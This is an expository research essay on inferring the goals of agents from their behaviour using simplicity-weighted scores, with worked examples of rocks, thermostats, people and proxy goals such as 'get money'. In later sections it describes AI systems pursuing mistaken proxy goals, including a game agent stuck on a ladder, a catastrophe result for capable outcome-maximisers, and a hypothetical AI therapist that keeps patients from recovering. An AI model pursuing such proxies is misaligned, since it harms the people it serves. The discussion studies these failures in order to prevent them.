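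The decoded map explained more moves when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty, which may be right, but allowing more positions also makes it easier to find one that justifies a given move. ADAM guards against this by penalizing beliefs, and this study has no such penalty. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the decoders found, because changing the activations at a single layer did not change its behavior in a preliminary test.

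Both language-model studies take the goal as given, so neither provides evidence about whether a simplicity prior would pick out the right one. Everitt and colleagues compare the model's performance with random behavior, and Arghal and colleagues compare the model's moves with optimal ones.

### The objection that no measure is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes both methods based on behavior and methods based on a model's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard begin with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. They argue that the definition of MEG makes the mouse goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

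These cases are weak objections to MEG. MEG is zero whenever all policies achieve the same utility, whether because there is no cheese or no escape. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG is zero when there is no cheese, but object that zero is then also the highest score any behavior can get. It should be, because no behavior in a grid without cheese could be evidence of wanting cheese.

Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. In general, MEG alone gives an observer no good way to distinguish a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more, as the enlarged goal region in CliffWorld shows.

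The net score does identify a goal, though not always the right one. Suppose all the food in the 20 rooms comes in blue wrappers. "Find food in blue wrappers" takes more bits to state than "find food", and exactly the same policies succeed at it, so the shorter goal scores higher. An extra condition raises the score only if it rules out enough random policies to offset the bits needed to state it, whether or not the agent cares about the condition.

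Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals leave a recognizable trace inside a model, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights did no better than chance.

This result may have more to do with raw weights than with goals. Multiplying a linear network's weight matrices gives the function it computes, so if the two tasks require different functions, that product would reveal the task. Xu and Rivera used activations, which did carry over from one dataset to another, though they revealed the training method.

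Another criticism is that MEG treats the rest of the world as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and an observer can recognize the bluff only by modeling what each mouse believes about the other. Rajcic and Søgaard show that this modeling quickly requires too much computation to be practical. None of the experiments above included a second agent.

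## Rocks, thermostats, idle agents and humans as test cases

Almost everyone would say that humans have goals and rocks don't. People disagree about thermostats, and an idle agent looks just like a rock. These cases test whether the net score, g(π|U) − K(U), correctly identifies which systems have goals.

In every row of the table, as in the 20 rooms, the behavior consists of 20 two-way choices. The uniform baseline is 20 coin flips, and the universal baseline is the output of a random program. The numbers are only illustrative because the lengths of the goals and programs are stipulated.

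| Case | Goal | Bits to state it | Net score, uniform | Net score, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the 20 food positions by heart | Find food | 8 | 12 | about 12 |
| Rock | Go left | 5 | 15 | about 0 or less |
| Working thermostat | Keep the room near 20 °C | 8 | 12 | about 0 |
| Thermostat with the heater stuck on | Keep the heater on | 5 | 15 | about 0 or less |
| Idle guard dog | Keep strangers out | 8 | 12 | about 12 |
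| Human with 3 scattered mistakes | Find food | 8 | 1.6 | about 1.6 |
| Human with 3 mistakes, all at red doors | Find food | 8 | 1.6 | about 1.6 |
| The same human | Find food, but never through red doors | 13 | 7 | about 7 |

### A rock that always goes left

Suppose the floor slopes left in every room, so a rock rolls left 20 times. Like the mechanism that always turns left, the rock nets 15 on the goal "go left" under the uniform baseline and about zero or less under the universal one. The agent that finds all the food nets only 12, so under the uniform baseline the rock is a better example of something with a goal than the agent.

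Other goals fit the rock too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest that one could view a rock as trying to convince all observers that it is a rock. That goal can't score more than 20 bits either, and it takes longer to state, so its net score is lower than that of "go left". The net score can rank silly goals for a rock, but it doesn't identify a sensible one.

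The uniform baseline goes wrong because it compares the rock with things that can turn right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a "cheese-craving stone" that replaces the mouse in the grid. The stone can't move, so it gets as much cheese as any stone could, and random behavior would get it just as much. If the observer lists only the actions available to the stone, there is one possible policy and g is 0 for every goal. The best net score is then −2, from the constant goal, which seems right for a stone.

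But it's hard to say which actions something can take. A robot that runs a fixed program in a fixed building can also do only one thing, if "can" means what the laws of physics allow given its present state. On that reading, nothing deterministic scores above 0. The usual solution is to ask what the robot's body could do with a different program. The rock has no program to replace, so the observer has to decide what to vary instead.

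### A working thermostat and a broken one

A thermostat controls a heater for 20 hours. At the start of each hour the room is too cold or too warm, depending on the weather, and switching the heater on or off corrects it. The thermostat makes the right choice every hour. Coin flips would do so with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so the thermostat gets a net score of 12 for the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C. Under the universal baseline, its net score is about zero, because the rule "on when cold, off when warm" is about as short as the goal.

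Suppose the thermostat breaks and leaves the heater on. If half the hours are cold, about 59 percent of random runs keep the room near 20 °C at least as well, and the broken thermostat nets −7.2 bits for that goal. But Abel and colleagues point out that one can also say a broken thermostat has the goal of giving the output it always gives. Under the uniform baseline, "keep the heater on" nets 15 bits, 3 more than the working thermostat gets for controlling the temperature.

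Even the working thermostat's net score depends on the alternatives the observer compares it with. The score is 12 when the observer compares single runs. If the alternatives are random tables that list a response to every possible history, it is more than two million bits, as it is for the agent that walks to visible food. Someone who opens the case might instead notice that there are only four ways to wire the device: always on, always off, the right way and the reverse. One wiring in four does as well, so g is 2 and the net score is −6.

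Opinions about thermostats vary nearly as much. McGregor and colleagues cite a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig as counting simple feedback systems as agents, but Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that such systems may behave like agents in some ways without being agents. McGregor and colleagues leave open whether these systems are agents and study "as-if" agency. They think a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something important.

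Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at the mechanism instead. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states, but process information by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

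The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them need be. A thermostat is not in Class III, but its exact class is unclear. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I, where the input can be worked out from the output, but knowing that the heater is on isn't enough to work out the temperature. It also lists "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for on/off ones, in Class II.

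This condition and the universal baseline both count against the thermostat, but for unrelated reasons. The condition requires a system to adapt, while the universal baseline gives credit for information that a random program would have to guess. An agent that recites 20 memorized food positions never changes its rule, so it fails the condition despite a net score of 12 under both baselines. A program that learns from experience passes the condition, but if it is short, it can get only a small net score under the universal baseline.

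The ranking matters if such scores are used to find a person. Gillen, Larsen and Crook worry that a search for intelligent agents could find thermometers, chess programs or evolution, which would have higher scores and simpler goals than any human. In the table, the working thermostat scores more than 10 bits higher than the careless human under the uniform baseline. *PreDCA* proposes accepting only candidates whose g is in the range expected of humans, but finding that range requires already having scored humans on roughly the right goals.

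### An idle agent

A guard dog lies on a porch beside a rock. Nobody comes all day, and neither moves. Twenty people might have come, ten strangers and ten neighbors, with no pattern for guessing which are which. The dog can tell them apart, and would have stood up for each stranger and stayed down for each neighbor.

An observer who scores only what happened can't tell the dog from the rock. Both lay still for 20 hours, so both get a net score of 15 for "lie still" under the uniform baseline. On a day without visitors, every policy keeps strangers out equally well, so both get a net score of −8 for that goal.

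The difference appears when the environment ζ includes the visitors who might have come. Suppose all 20 are equally likely. The dog makes the right decision about each one, so it scores 20 bits and nets 12. The rock's behavior is correct only for the ten neighbors, and it nets −7.2. The universal baseline hardly changes the dog's score, since a random program could identify the strangers only by chance. A dog that picked out strangers by a short rule would score much less, like the thermostat.

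The chance of a visitor doesn't affect the score g unless it is zero, because g depends only on how ζ ranks the policies. The dog's policy ranks first whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. If the chance is exactly zero, all policies tie and g drops from 20 to 0. This seems right for a guard dog, which has to be ready for rare events. Far-fetched situations don't outweigh ordinary ones, because they only break ties between policies that do equally well in the ordinary ones. Suppose we add 20 much rarer visitors, all equally likely, such as parachutists, and the dog responds correctly to ten of them. To match the dog, a policy must respond correctly to all the ordinary visitors and at least ten of the parachutists, which raises g only from 20 to 20.8.

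So the observer needs the whole policy, including responses to events that have not happened. McGregor and colleagues assume that the theorist knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to any series of inputs. Without that knowledge, simplicity is a poor guide to an idle agent. If the rock's policy, "lie still whoever comes", takes 5 bits and the dog's takes 20, an observer with a simplicity prior over policies will think the rock's policy about 33,000 times more probable after a quiet day. If the observer then rings the doorbell and the dog stands up, that rules out the rock's policy, though 19 of the dog's 20 decisions are still unknown.

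Kagan and colleagues also argue that agency depends on what a system could do under other conditions. For example, the best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards but would probably have won with different ones. The score g handles this case well if ζ covers all the ways the cards might fall, because g averages over them. Another example is a brain in a body that can't carry out the actions it intends. If ζ contains only that body, all the brain's commands have the same result and g is 0. For the brain to get a higher score, the observer has to include bodies that would carry out its commands.

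### Scattered mistakes and systematic ones

Gillen, Larsen and Crook expect a person's irrationality to show up as a lower g rather than a stranger goal. This holds for the careless walker who makes 3 scattered mistakes in 20 rooms, but only because it takes a few extra bits to state that the goal has exceptions.

Watching for longer barely widens this margin. Suppose the person walks through 200 rooms and misses the food in 30, again with no pattern. Listing the exceptions now raises g by 118.6 bits and takes 118.3 bits to write down, and the overhead grows by only the few bits needed to state a larger number. If the overhead is 8 bits, "find food" wins by about 7.7 bits when one bit of success offsets one bit of complexity. If each bit of success offset 1.1 bits of complexity, the goal with 30 listed exceptions would win instead. With 20 rooms, the rate had to reach about 1.46 before that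 happened.

When the mistakes have a pattern, as with the blue doors earlier, the claim fails, and more data makes the failure worse. Suppose the person misses the food only when it is behind a red door, and adding "never through red doors" to the goal takes 5 bits. With three mistakes in 20 rooms, the amended goal is about 42 times more probable than "find food". With 30 in 200 rooms, it nets 187 bits against 73 for "find food", so it is about 2¹¹⁴ times more probable. But the extra data doesn't help determine whether avoiding red doors is a preference or a mistake.

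Complicated biases also end up being treated as part of the goal, but only after more observations. Each additional room with a red door adds to what the amended goal can explain, while the rule stays the same length. Over 200 rooms, any rule shorter than about 119 bits would be worth adding. Armstrong and Mindermann's main example of a complicated bias was anchoring, and they assumed an observer who knows the person's whole policy. That observer has so many choices to account for that adding even a long description of anchoring to the person's goal could save more bits than it uses.

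Everitt and colleagues compare an agent's performance with what it is able to achieve, but this works around the problem only if the agent tries when its ability is tested. If the red doors are too heavy for the person to open, finding the food in 17 rooms earns a full score for "find food". Someone who avoids red doors on principle would also avoid them in the test, and the tester would record an inability.

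An assistant that relied on the inferred goal would not take the food behind red doors. This is right if the person thinks that food belongs to someone else, but a person who just hasn't noticed that red doors open would miss meals for no reason.

### The objection that humans have no utility function

Perhaps no utility function describes a person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the "preferentist" approach, which treats human preferences as basic. One of the four theses it attributes to that approach is that human behavior approximately maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent. Behavioral economics offers many apparent counterexamples, such as the Allais paradox.

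Kosoy finds the objection "deeply unconvincing", as she writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She suspects that a large part of the research on irrationality doesn't replicate. Her more interesting argument is that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational. Learning about such a mistake changes how they behave, unless the mistake is too small to be worth the effort. She concludes that irrationality is not a basic fact about human preferences but some combination of three things:

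- limits on computation or information;
- errors that vanish in the relevant limit, for instance as an agent gets more data;
- random noise, or some other effect that is not part of the cognitive algorithm.

Her argument suggests a test for the red doors. The person walks through 20 rooms and misses the food behind three red doors. Someone then explains that there is food behind red doors too. In 20 more rooms, again with three red doors that hide food, the person finds all of it. If "until someone explains" takes 6 bits, four accounts of this person under the uniform baseline compare as follows.

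| Account | Bits to state it | g | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants food | 8 | 26.6 | 18.6 |
| Wants food, but never through red doors | 13 | 26.6 | 13.6 |
| Wants food, but never through red doors until someone explains | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| Wants food, and at first believes there is none behind red doors | 13 | 40 | 27 |

The explanation counts against a permanent dislike of red doors. But if the observer may ascribe only goals, the third account wins, which implies that the person's preferences changed. The fourth account can win only under a measure that also allows beliefs and counts their complexity, as ADAM does. It wins there because someone with a false belief will drop it on learning the truth, so the account doesn't have to include the explanation. It does have to include how firmly the person held the belief, which the table leaves out. This is an example of Kosoy's limits on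 information, and here she seems to be right that the whole policy contains evidence of a mistake.

The test is less useful for people who don't change. A person with a phobia may agree that red doors are harmless and still refuse to open one. They then take the same route through the rooms as someone who avoids red doors on principle. Kosoy could say that the phobia isn't part of the cognitive algorithm, but the observer would need some way to know what is. A change of mind also doesn't always correct a mistake, since a good salesperson can talk people out of things they really want. The same doubt applies to the people who changed their answers to the Allais paradox because of an argument.

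Limits on memory can make random behavior optimal. McGregor and colleagues use the example of an absent-minded driver, who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the current one is the first or the second. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. One who exits with probability ⅓ each time gets 4/3 on average, which is the best a driver without memory can do. This driver will seem noisy and rather poor to an observer who compares them with people who remember the first exit, but will seem to be doing as well as possible if the observer compares them only with other forgetful people.

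Kosoy also defends expected utility more generally. She argues that theorems deriving it from simple assumptions are evidence for it, but that its main support is the work built on it in control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She thinks a critic should offer a better alternative, or a concrete problem that no one can solve without one. She accepts some departures from expected utility, such as quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best few percent of its options, but notes that these came out of work on specific problems.

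That is a good reason to keep using utility functions in a theory of agents, but it doesn't show that any particular person has a high net score on a goal they would recognize as their own. Gillen, Larsen and Crook don't assume that people have an explicit utility function in their heads. They consider the possibility that humans score very low on every goal they would endorse, in which case the formula would select some simple goal whose best outcome nobody wants. They think it more likely that people are fairly good at maximizing something they would endorse, but they regard this as an empirical question.

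### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

In all four cases the result depended on choices made by the observer. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition of agency with four conditions, and claim that each depends on a commitment the observer has to bring. Together these commitments make up a "reference frame":

- a boundary between the agent and its surroundings;
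- a choice of causal variables, to settle whether the agent is the source of its own actions;
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones;
- a choice of which changes in behavior count as adapting.

The source of action matters a great deal for rocks. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could say that the wall takes the action of falling over, but the push came from the ball. Suppose a rock rolls down a gully that bends left or right 20 times without a pattern, and the goal "go downhill" takes 6 bits to describe. If the observer treats the bends as 20 choices by the rock, its policy is a patternless list that takes about 20 bits. The rock then gets a net score of about 14 bits even under the universal baseline, the same as if it had memorized the route. If the observer instead counts the slope beneath the rock as an input, the policy is just "go to the lower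 side", and the net score falls to about zero. So the universal baseline excludes rocks only if the observer has drawn the boundary between the rock and its surroundings well.

Speed depends on a frame of reference and is still objective, so Kagan and colleagues go too far when they object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and no longer an objective feature of a system. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet, and they leave the mathematical definition of their frames to future work. The net score has only a partial conversion rule. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant, but changing the set of alternatives moved the thermostat's score from −6 to more than two million.

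Kagan and colleagues' own criterion, that a system's rule must change with its past activity, also depends on a frame. A learning program can be described as a fixed program that keeps updating its memory, which would put it in Class II. It belongs in Class III only if the observer counts part of that memory as the rule. Abel and colleagues make the same point about policies. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive by one standard but fixed by another, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

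Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are possible. They also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. This works for the rock, because if someone carries it to a different gully, it will follow the new slope instead of repeating the old list of turns. The frame in which it had memorized a route therefore gives false predictions. Prediction doesn't help with the thermostat, because the observer who counts four possible wirings and the one who counts every possible table of responses expect exactly the same behavior. They still disagree by two million bits about whether it has a goal.

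## When a simple but unintended goal wins

A contrived goal gets a low net score because it takes about as many bits to state as the behavior it explains. The opposite error is to choose a goal that is too short. Most people earn money, save it and try not to waste it, so "get money" explains much of what they do. It also takes far fewer bits to state than all the things they want the money for.

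Let U be the goal a person really has, and let V be a shorter goal, or proxy, that their behavior also serves. The weighting by simplicity and success favors V if g(π|V) − K(V) is greater than g(π|U) − K(U). Rearranging gives

$$K(U) - K(V) \;>\; g(\pi \mid U) - g(\pi \mid V).$$

A proxy goal beats the intended goal if it saves more bits of description than it loses in score. A comment on *PreDCA* raises this problem for Kosoy's formula. Let V be happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, and U be what people would value if they were much smarter, which excludes putting everyone's brain in a vat. An average person's behavior probably serves both goals about equally well, and V plausibly has a shorter description, so the formula would favor V.

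### Getting money

Suppose a woman makes 1,000 choices between two options and always takes the one that better serves her own aims. In 980 cases, that option also leaves her with more money. In the other 20, she gives up money for something else, such as an afternoon with her children. Each choice involves the same amount of money, and the baseline is uniform. Her aims take 500 bits to state, and the goal "get money" takes 20.

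Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ serves her aims as well as hers does, so her aims score 1,000 bits. About 2¹³⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies make at least as much money as hers, so "get money" scores 862 bits. The proxy's score is 138 bits lower, but its description is 480 bits shorter, so it comes out 342 bits ahead. "Stay alive" could win in the same way, since nearly everything she wants requires her to be alive.

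Watching her for longer helps identify her real aims, because the difference in length stays the same while the difference in score grows. If she keeps giving up money in 2 percent of her choices, her real aims become the preferred explanation after about 3,400 choices. If stating those aims required a million bits, it would take about seven million choices.

Before then, the observer may add some of her aims to the proxy. Suppose "be home for the children's birthdays" takes 30 bits to add and accounts for 4 of the 20 exceptions. Adding it would raise g by only 23 bits, so the observer leaves it out. After 2,000 choices, it accounts for 8 of 40 exceptions and would raise g by 46 bits, so the observer includes it. An aim that never conflicts with money is never added. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example that he doesn't want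 a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it.

### A shopper who buys red things

A proxy can also win by coincidence. Suppose a shopper passes 20 products and takes the ones she needs for a tomato and pepper stew. "Buy what the stew needs" takes 15 bits to state, and "buy red things" takes 6. If the ingredients are all red and none of the other products are, both goals score 20 bits for fitting her choices, and "buy red things" wins by 9 bits because it is shorter to state.

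Now suppose two of the products she leaves on the shelf are red, a candle and a toy car. The score of "red things" drops to 12.3 bits, but it still beats the stew by 1.3 bits. The stew pulls ahead only with a third exception. An assistant that learned her goal from the first two cases might buy something red that has no use in a stew, such as a fire extinguisher, on the next shopping trip.

False beliefs allow further explanations of behavior. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the better explanation.

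### Means mistaken for ends

Money is a means to other things, and means are especially strong proxies for goals because people spend so much of their time on them. In an essay on inferring goals with a slightly wrong model, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 percent of their actions correctly.

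If each day is a two-way choice, the real goal scores 100 bits and "do boring tasks" scores 93.3, so the real goal loses if its description is 7 bits longer. It can also lose when the descriptions are equally long, if the observer misunderstands how the work leads to the goal. If that misunderstanding makes the observer get two days wrong, the real goal scores 87.7 bits.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of how someone works would reveal what the work is for. They find this reasonable but warn that a model of the underlying mechanism doesn't always predict better than a cruder one. In language modeling, for example, models based on grammatical trees had done worse than models that treated text as a sequence of words.

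*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage mistaking a means for an end can do. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

The paper's formal example has three states. In the starting state, the agent can try to move on, but each one-step attempt succeeds with only a small probability ε. In the middle state, the agent loses 1 point per step and can stay or move on. The final state gives the agent M points and sends it back to the start. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.97 points per step.

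Suppose the observer notices that people try to reach the middle state and gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. Staying there earns 5 proxy points per step, while moving on earns about 1.03. An assistant that maximizes the proxy stays in the middle state forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of a state's usefulness into its reward has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

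The score g partly protects against choosing the proxy, because someone who wanted to be in the middle state would have stayed there. Only one of the four combinations of "move" and "stay" in the first two states does as well at the real goal as always moving on, so the real goal scores 2 bits. Two of the four spend at least as much time in the middle state as always moving on does, so the proxy scores 1 bit. But this gives the real goal an advantage of only one bit, so a proxy whose description is two bits shorter still wins.

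The standard method of learning rewards from people's choices between short clips of behavior lacks even this protection. It assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, and each comparison covers a single step, the method learns how useful each state is and treats that as its reward. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which an agent played the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

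How much harm a proxy does also depends on how capable the agent pursuing it is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes almost any fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though random behavior would be safe. Specifying a safe goal would take an impractically large number of bits of information about what people want. A goal stated in 20 bits can carry at most about 20 bits of that information, so a preference for short goals favors goals that contain too little of it. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, but it gives up some of what a more capable assistant could do.

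### Goals that differ only in new situations

Sometimes the proxy and the real goal agree in every situation the observer has seen. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent gets 1 point for reaching a green block. They gave the network the correct rewards, but it learned to output 0 if a green block is visible and 1 if not. This matches the rewards because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When they removed the block from the image, the network's output was close to 1.

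Michaud and colleagues then tested the learned reward in a grid with two blocks. Its outputs were badly wrong, but an agent trained on them still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They point out that the agent would do badly in a grid with an object that destroys all the green blocks, because the learned reward would lead it straight to that object. The score g can reveal the error only if ζ includes such an object. If it does and the observed agent ignores the object, many policies that head for it will do better on the proxy than the agent does, so the proxy's g falls.

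An observer can add a potential to any reward function without changing the behavior it predicts. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a fixed environment, the only other changes that preserve this behavior are to rewards in situations that the agent's policy never reaches. Adding a potential can move a reward from an outcome to the action that leads to it.

Suppose a commuter can reach the office only by bus. A reward of 10 for arriving at the office then produces the same behavior as a reward of 10 for boarding the bus. If the route changes and the bus no longer goes to the office, a commuter rewarded for arriving stops taking it, but one rewarded for boarding keeps taking it, because boarding is now the goal and not just a way to get to the office.

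Researchers often deal with this ambiguity by adding a rule that selects one reward function from those that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does so, and acknowledges that the selected function may not be the agent's own if the assumed model of behavior is wrong. A simplicity prior is another such rule, and it will select "board the bus" over "get to the office" if "board the bus" is shorter.

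Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Under one set of beliefs about what causes recovery, the first treatment works in 20 percent of these patients and the second in 80 percent. Under another, the rates are 80 and 40 percent. Both sets fit all the earlier data, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. The paper derives a test for when past behavior rules out a choice, and in this example the test rules out neither treatment.

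### Goals that are short in one vocabulary

The length of a goal's description depends on which concepts the language already contains. If an observer models the woman's life through her bank records, "raise the balance" is nearly a single symbol, but her friendships would take a long description in terms of payments. In a language with words for family, health and friendship, her aims might take 100 bits instead of 500. Their net score would then be 900, higher than the 842 for "get money".

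Translating between the two languages requires a dictionary of human concepts, which could easily be longer than the money goal's 342-bit advantage. Supplying the dictionary might help, but someone has to choose which concepts to include, and any concept the observer leaves out still takes many bits to describe.

The same effect may explain a result from Michaud and colleagues' tests on Atari games. The learned reward function responded mostly to the score display in Seaquest and to the ball in Breakout. Both games show the score, but Breakout updates it one step too late for the network to use. When rules are written in terms of pixels, "the score display changed" is much shorter than any description of what the player did to earn the points.

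### Changing the exchange rate

If simplicity gives the proxy too much of an advantage, an obvious response is to give success more weight. If that weight is β, the proxy wins when K(U) − K(V) is greater than β times the difference in score. "Get money" loses to the woman's real aims once β is above about 3.5.

But a higher β also favors a version of the proxy that lists its exceptions. Listing her 20 exceptions takes 138 bits, plus perhaps 10 to encode that there are exceptions and how many.

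| Goal | Bits to state it | g | Net score, β = ½ | Net score, β = 1 | Net score, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own aims | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Get money | 20 | 862 | 411 | 842 | 3,428 |
| Get money, except in 20 listed choices | 168 | 1,000 | 332 | 832 | 3,832 |
| Do exactly what she does | 1,005 | 1,000 | −505 | −5 | 2,995 |

Her real aims don't win at any value of β, because the goal with listed exceptions fits her behavior just as well and is 332 bits shorter. β only determines whether the observer ignores her afternoons with her children or treats them as arbitrary exceptions. Her real aims can win only when listing the exceptions takes more bits than stating the reasons for them. That requires more data or a better vocabulary.

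A higher β also turns more mistakes into preferences, as with the careless agent in the 20 rooms.

Replacing 2^g with a factor that peaks at human-level success would count against contrived goals, but it would help the real goal only if the peak is in the right place. If the observer expects people to score about 900, the woman's 862 for "get money" is closer to that level than her 1,000 for her own aims. To set the peak correctly, the observer would need to know how well people achieve what they really want, which requires knowing what they want.

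### Choosing better tests

An observer who can design situations can offer the woman choices between money and something she cares about more. About 80 extra choices of this kind would put her real aims ahead. Without designed choices, this would take about 2,400 more observations.

Such tests can also make an inferred goal safe to use even if they don't identify it completely. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will work in a new environment if the training environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent. This means the environments must differ enough that no table is a weighted combination of the others.

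However, the observer has to think of an aim before testing for it, and some tests are unethical, such as threatening a person's life to find out whether they value anything above survival. Arghal and colleagues also doubt that agents based on language models meet the conditions of Amin and Singh's method, which include perfect generalization to new environments.

### Restricting the goals

Many methods reduce the ambiguity by considering only certain reward functions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on rewards that are sparse or have low rank (a few patterns generate the whole table of rewards). Other methods allow rewards to depend only on the state of the world.

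These limits work better against contrived goals than against proxies. A bank balance is part of the state of the world, so "get money" passes the second test. It could also be written as a sparse reward given on payday, which is a step in nearly all of the woman's plans. Limiting goals to the current state may also exclude things she really wants, such as keeping a promise, unless the state includes a record of what she promised.

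Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* instead defends learning people's means on purpose. An assistant would help with aims such as scheduling an appointment or acquiring resources, without trying to work out what its user ultimately wants. An assistant that makes money for the woman does little harm if she can still decide how to spend it.

Leaving out that condition is dangerous. "Get money" and "get money that she controls" may fit her past behavior equally well, because nobody has made money for her and kept it from her. The second goal is longer, so the formula scores the first higher. The narrow approach therefore needs someone to specify what control means, and Arbital acknowledges that it may not be enough for machines whose plans are much better than human ones.

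### Assuming more about people

The remaining option is to add explicit normative assumptions, such as a model of how people turn goals into actions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI must understand human biases to do better than people by using inferred preferences, and that this seems very hard even with unlimited data. A better model can help in a particular case. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days for a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes gives a high probability that this person doesn't care about the task, while a model that also allows for procrastination never does.

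A wrong assumption about how people's goals shape their behavior can lead to inferring the wrong goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that this almost always happens. It proposes learning the connection between behavior and rewards from examples of behavior labeled with the correct rewards. Such labels are easy to get when an experimenter assigns the task, but much harder for what people want from life.

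De Font-Reaulx proposes assuming that people's values have a rational structure. Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu, and an observer who ignores this may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. He therefore defines the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. An observer can then predict that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because most people want to stay healthy.

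This could reduce K(U) considerably. If a few basic values generated most of the woman's aims and the whole description took 150 bits, her aims would beat "get money" by 8 bits. But the observer would also have to know her beliefs, and describing them takes bits too. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when the beliefs are false, as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless.

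An observer could also exclude known proxies one at a time, for instance by assuming that nobody wants money for its own sake. A hypothetical example from Marklund and colleagues suggests that this may not be enough. In it, an AI therapist helps patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn to resist an urge for longer and longer periods. If the AI learns to value short periods of resistance, it may keep patients at that stage, because a cured patient provides nothing more that it values. The company could correct this once it noticed, but the AI might then pursue another intermediate step, and the company would have to correct that too.

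## Finding agents and their goals inside a model of the world

The net score and ADAM both need a complete policy, but nobody has ever observed a person's complete policy. The woman who made 1,000 choices between money and other things will never meet most of the situations her policy covers. To infer her goal, an AI has to fill in the rest of the policy, and the obvious source is its own model of the world. If that model contains her brain as a running program, the AI can work out what the program would do with any input, including inputs she will never receive.

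Vanessa Kosoy designed an alignment protocol around this idea. It first uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to determine which programs a hypothetical universe runs. It then uses a measure of agency to identify which of those programs are agents and to infer each agent's goal. Finally, the AI identifies its user among these agents and pursues the user's goal.

### Which programs a universe runs

AIXI and most other models of ideal agents describe the world from the agent's own point of view, as a rule that predicts observations from actions. Such a rule can predict every pixel of a camera's picture without any part of the rule representing a person. It also makes some implausible hypotheses too simple, as Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in the 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera. If the AI's hypotheses are about pixels,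 "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics, so the AI has to take it seriously. A physicist's hypotheses are about particles or fields, and in those terms "a towel is covering this camera" is an enormously complicated condition, so the idea that the laws change when it holds isn't worth considering.

Kosoy's physicalist agent instead considers hypotheses that describe the whole universe from the outside. It looks for places where the universe runs the agent's own source code, and it should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. It can look for other programs in the same way.

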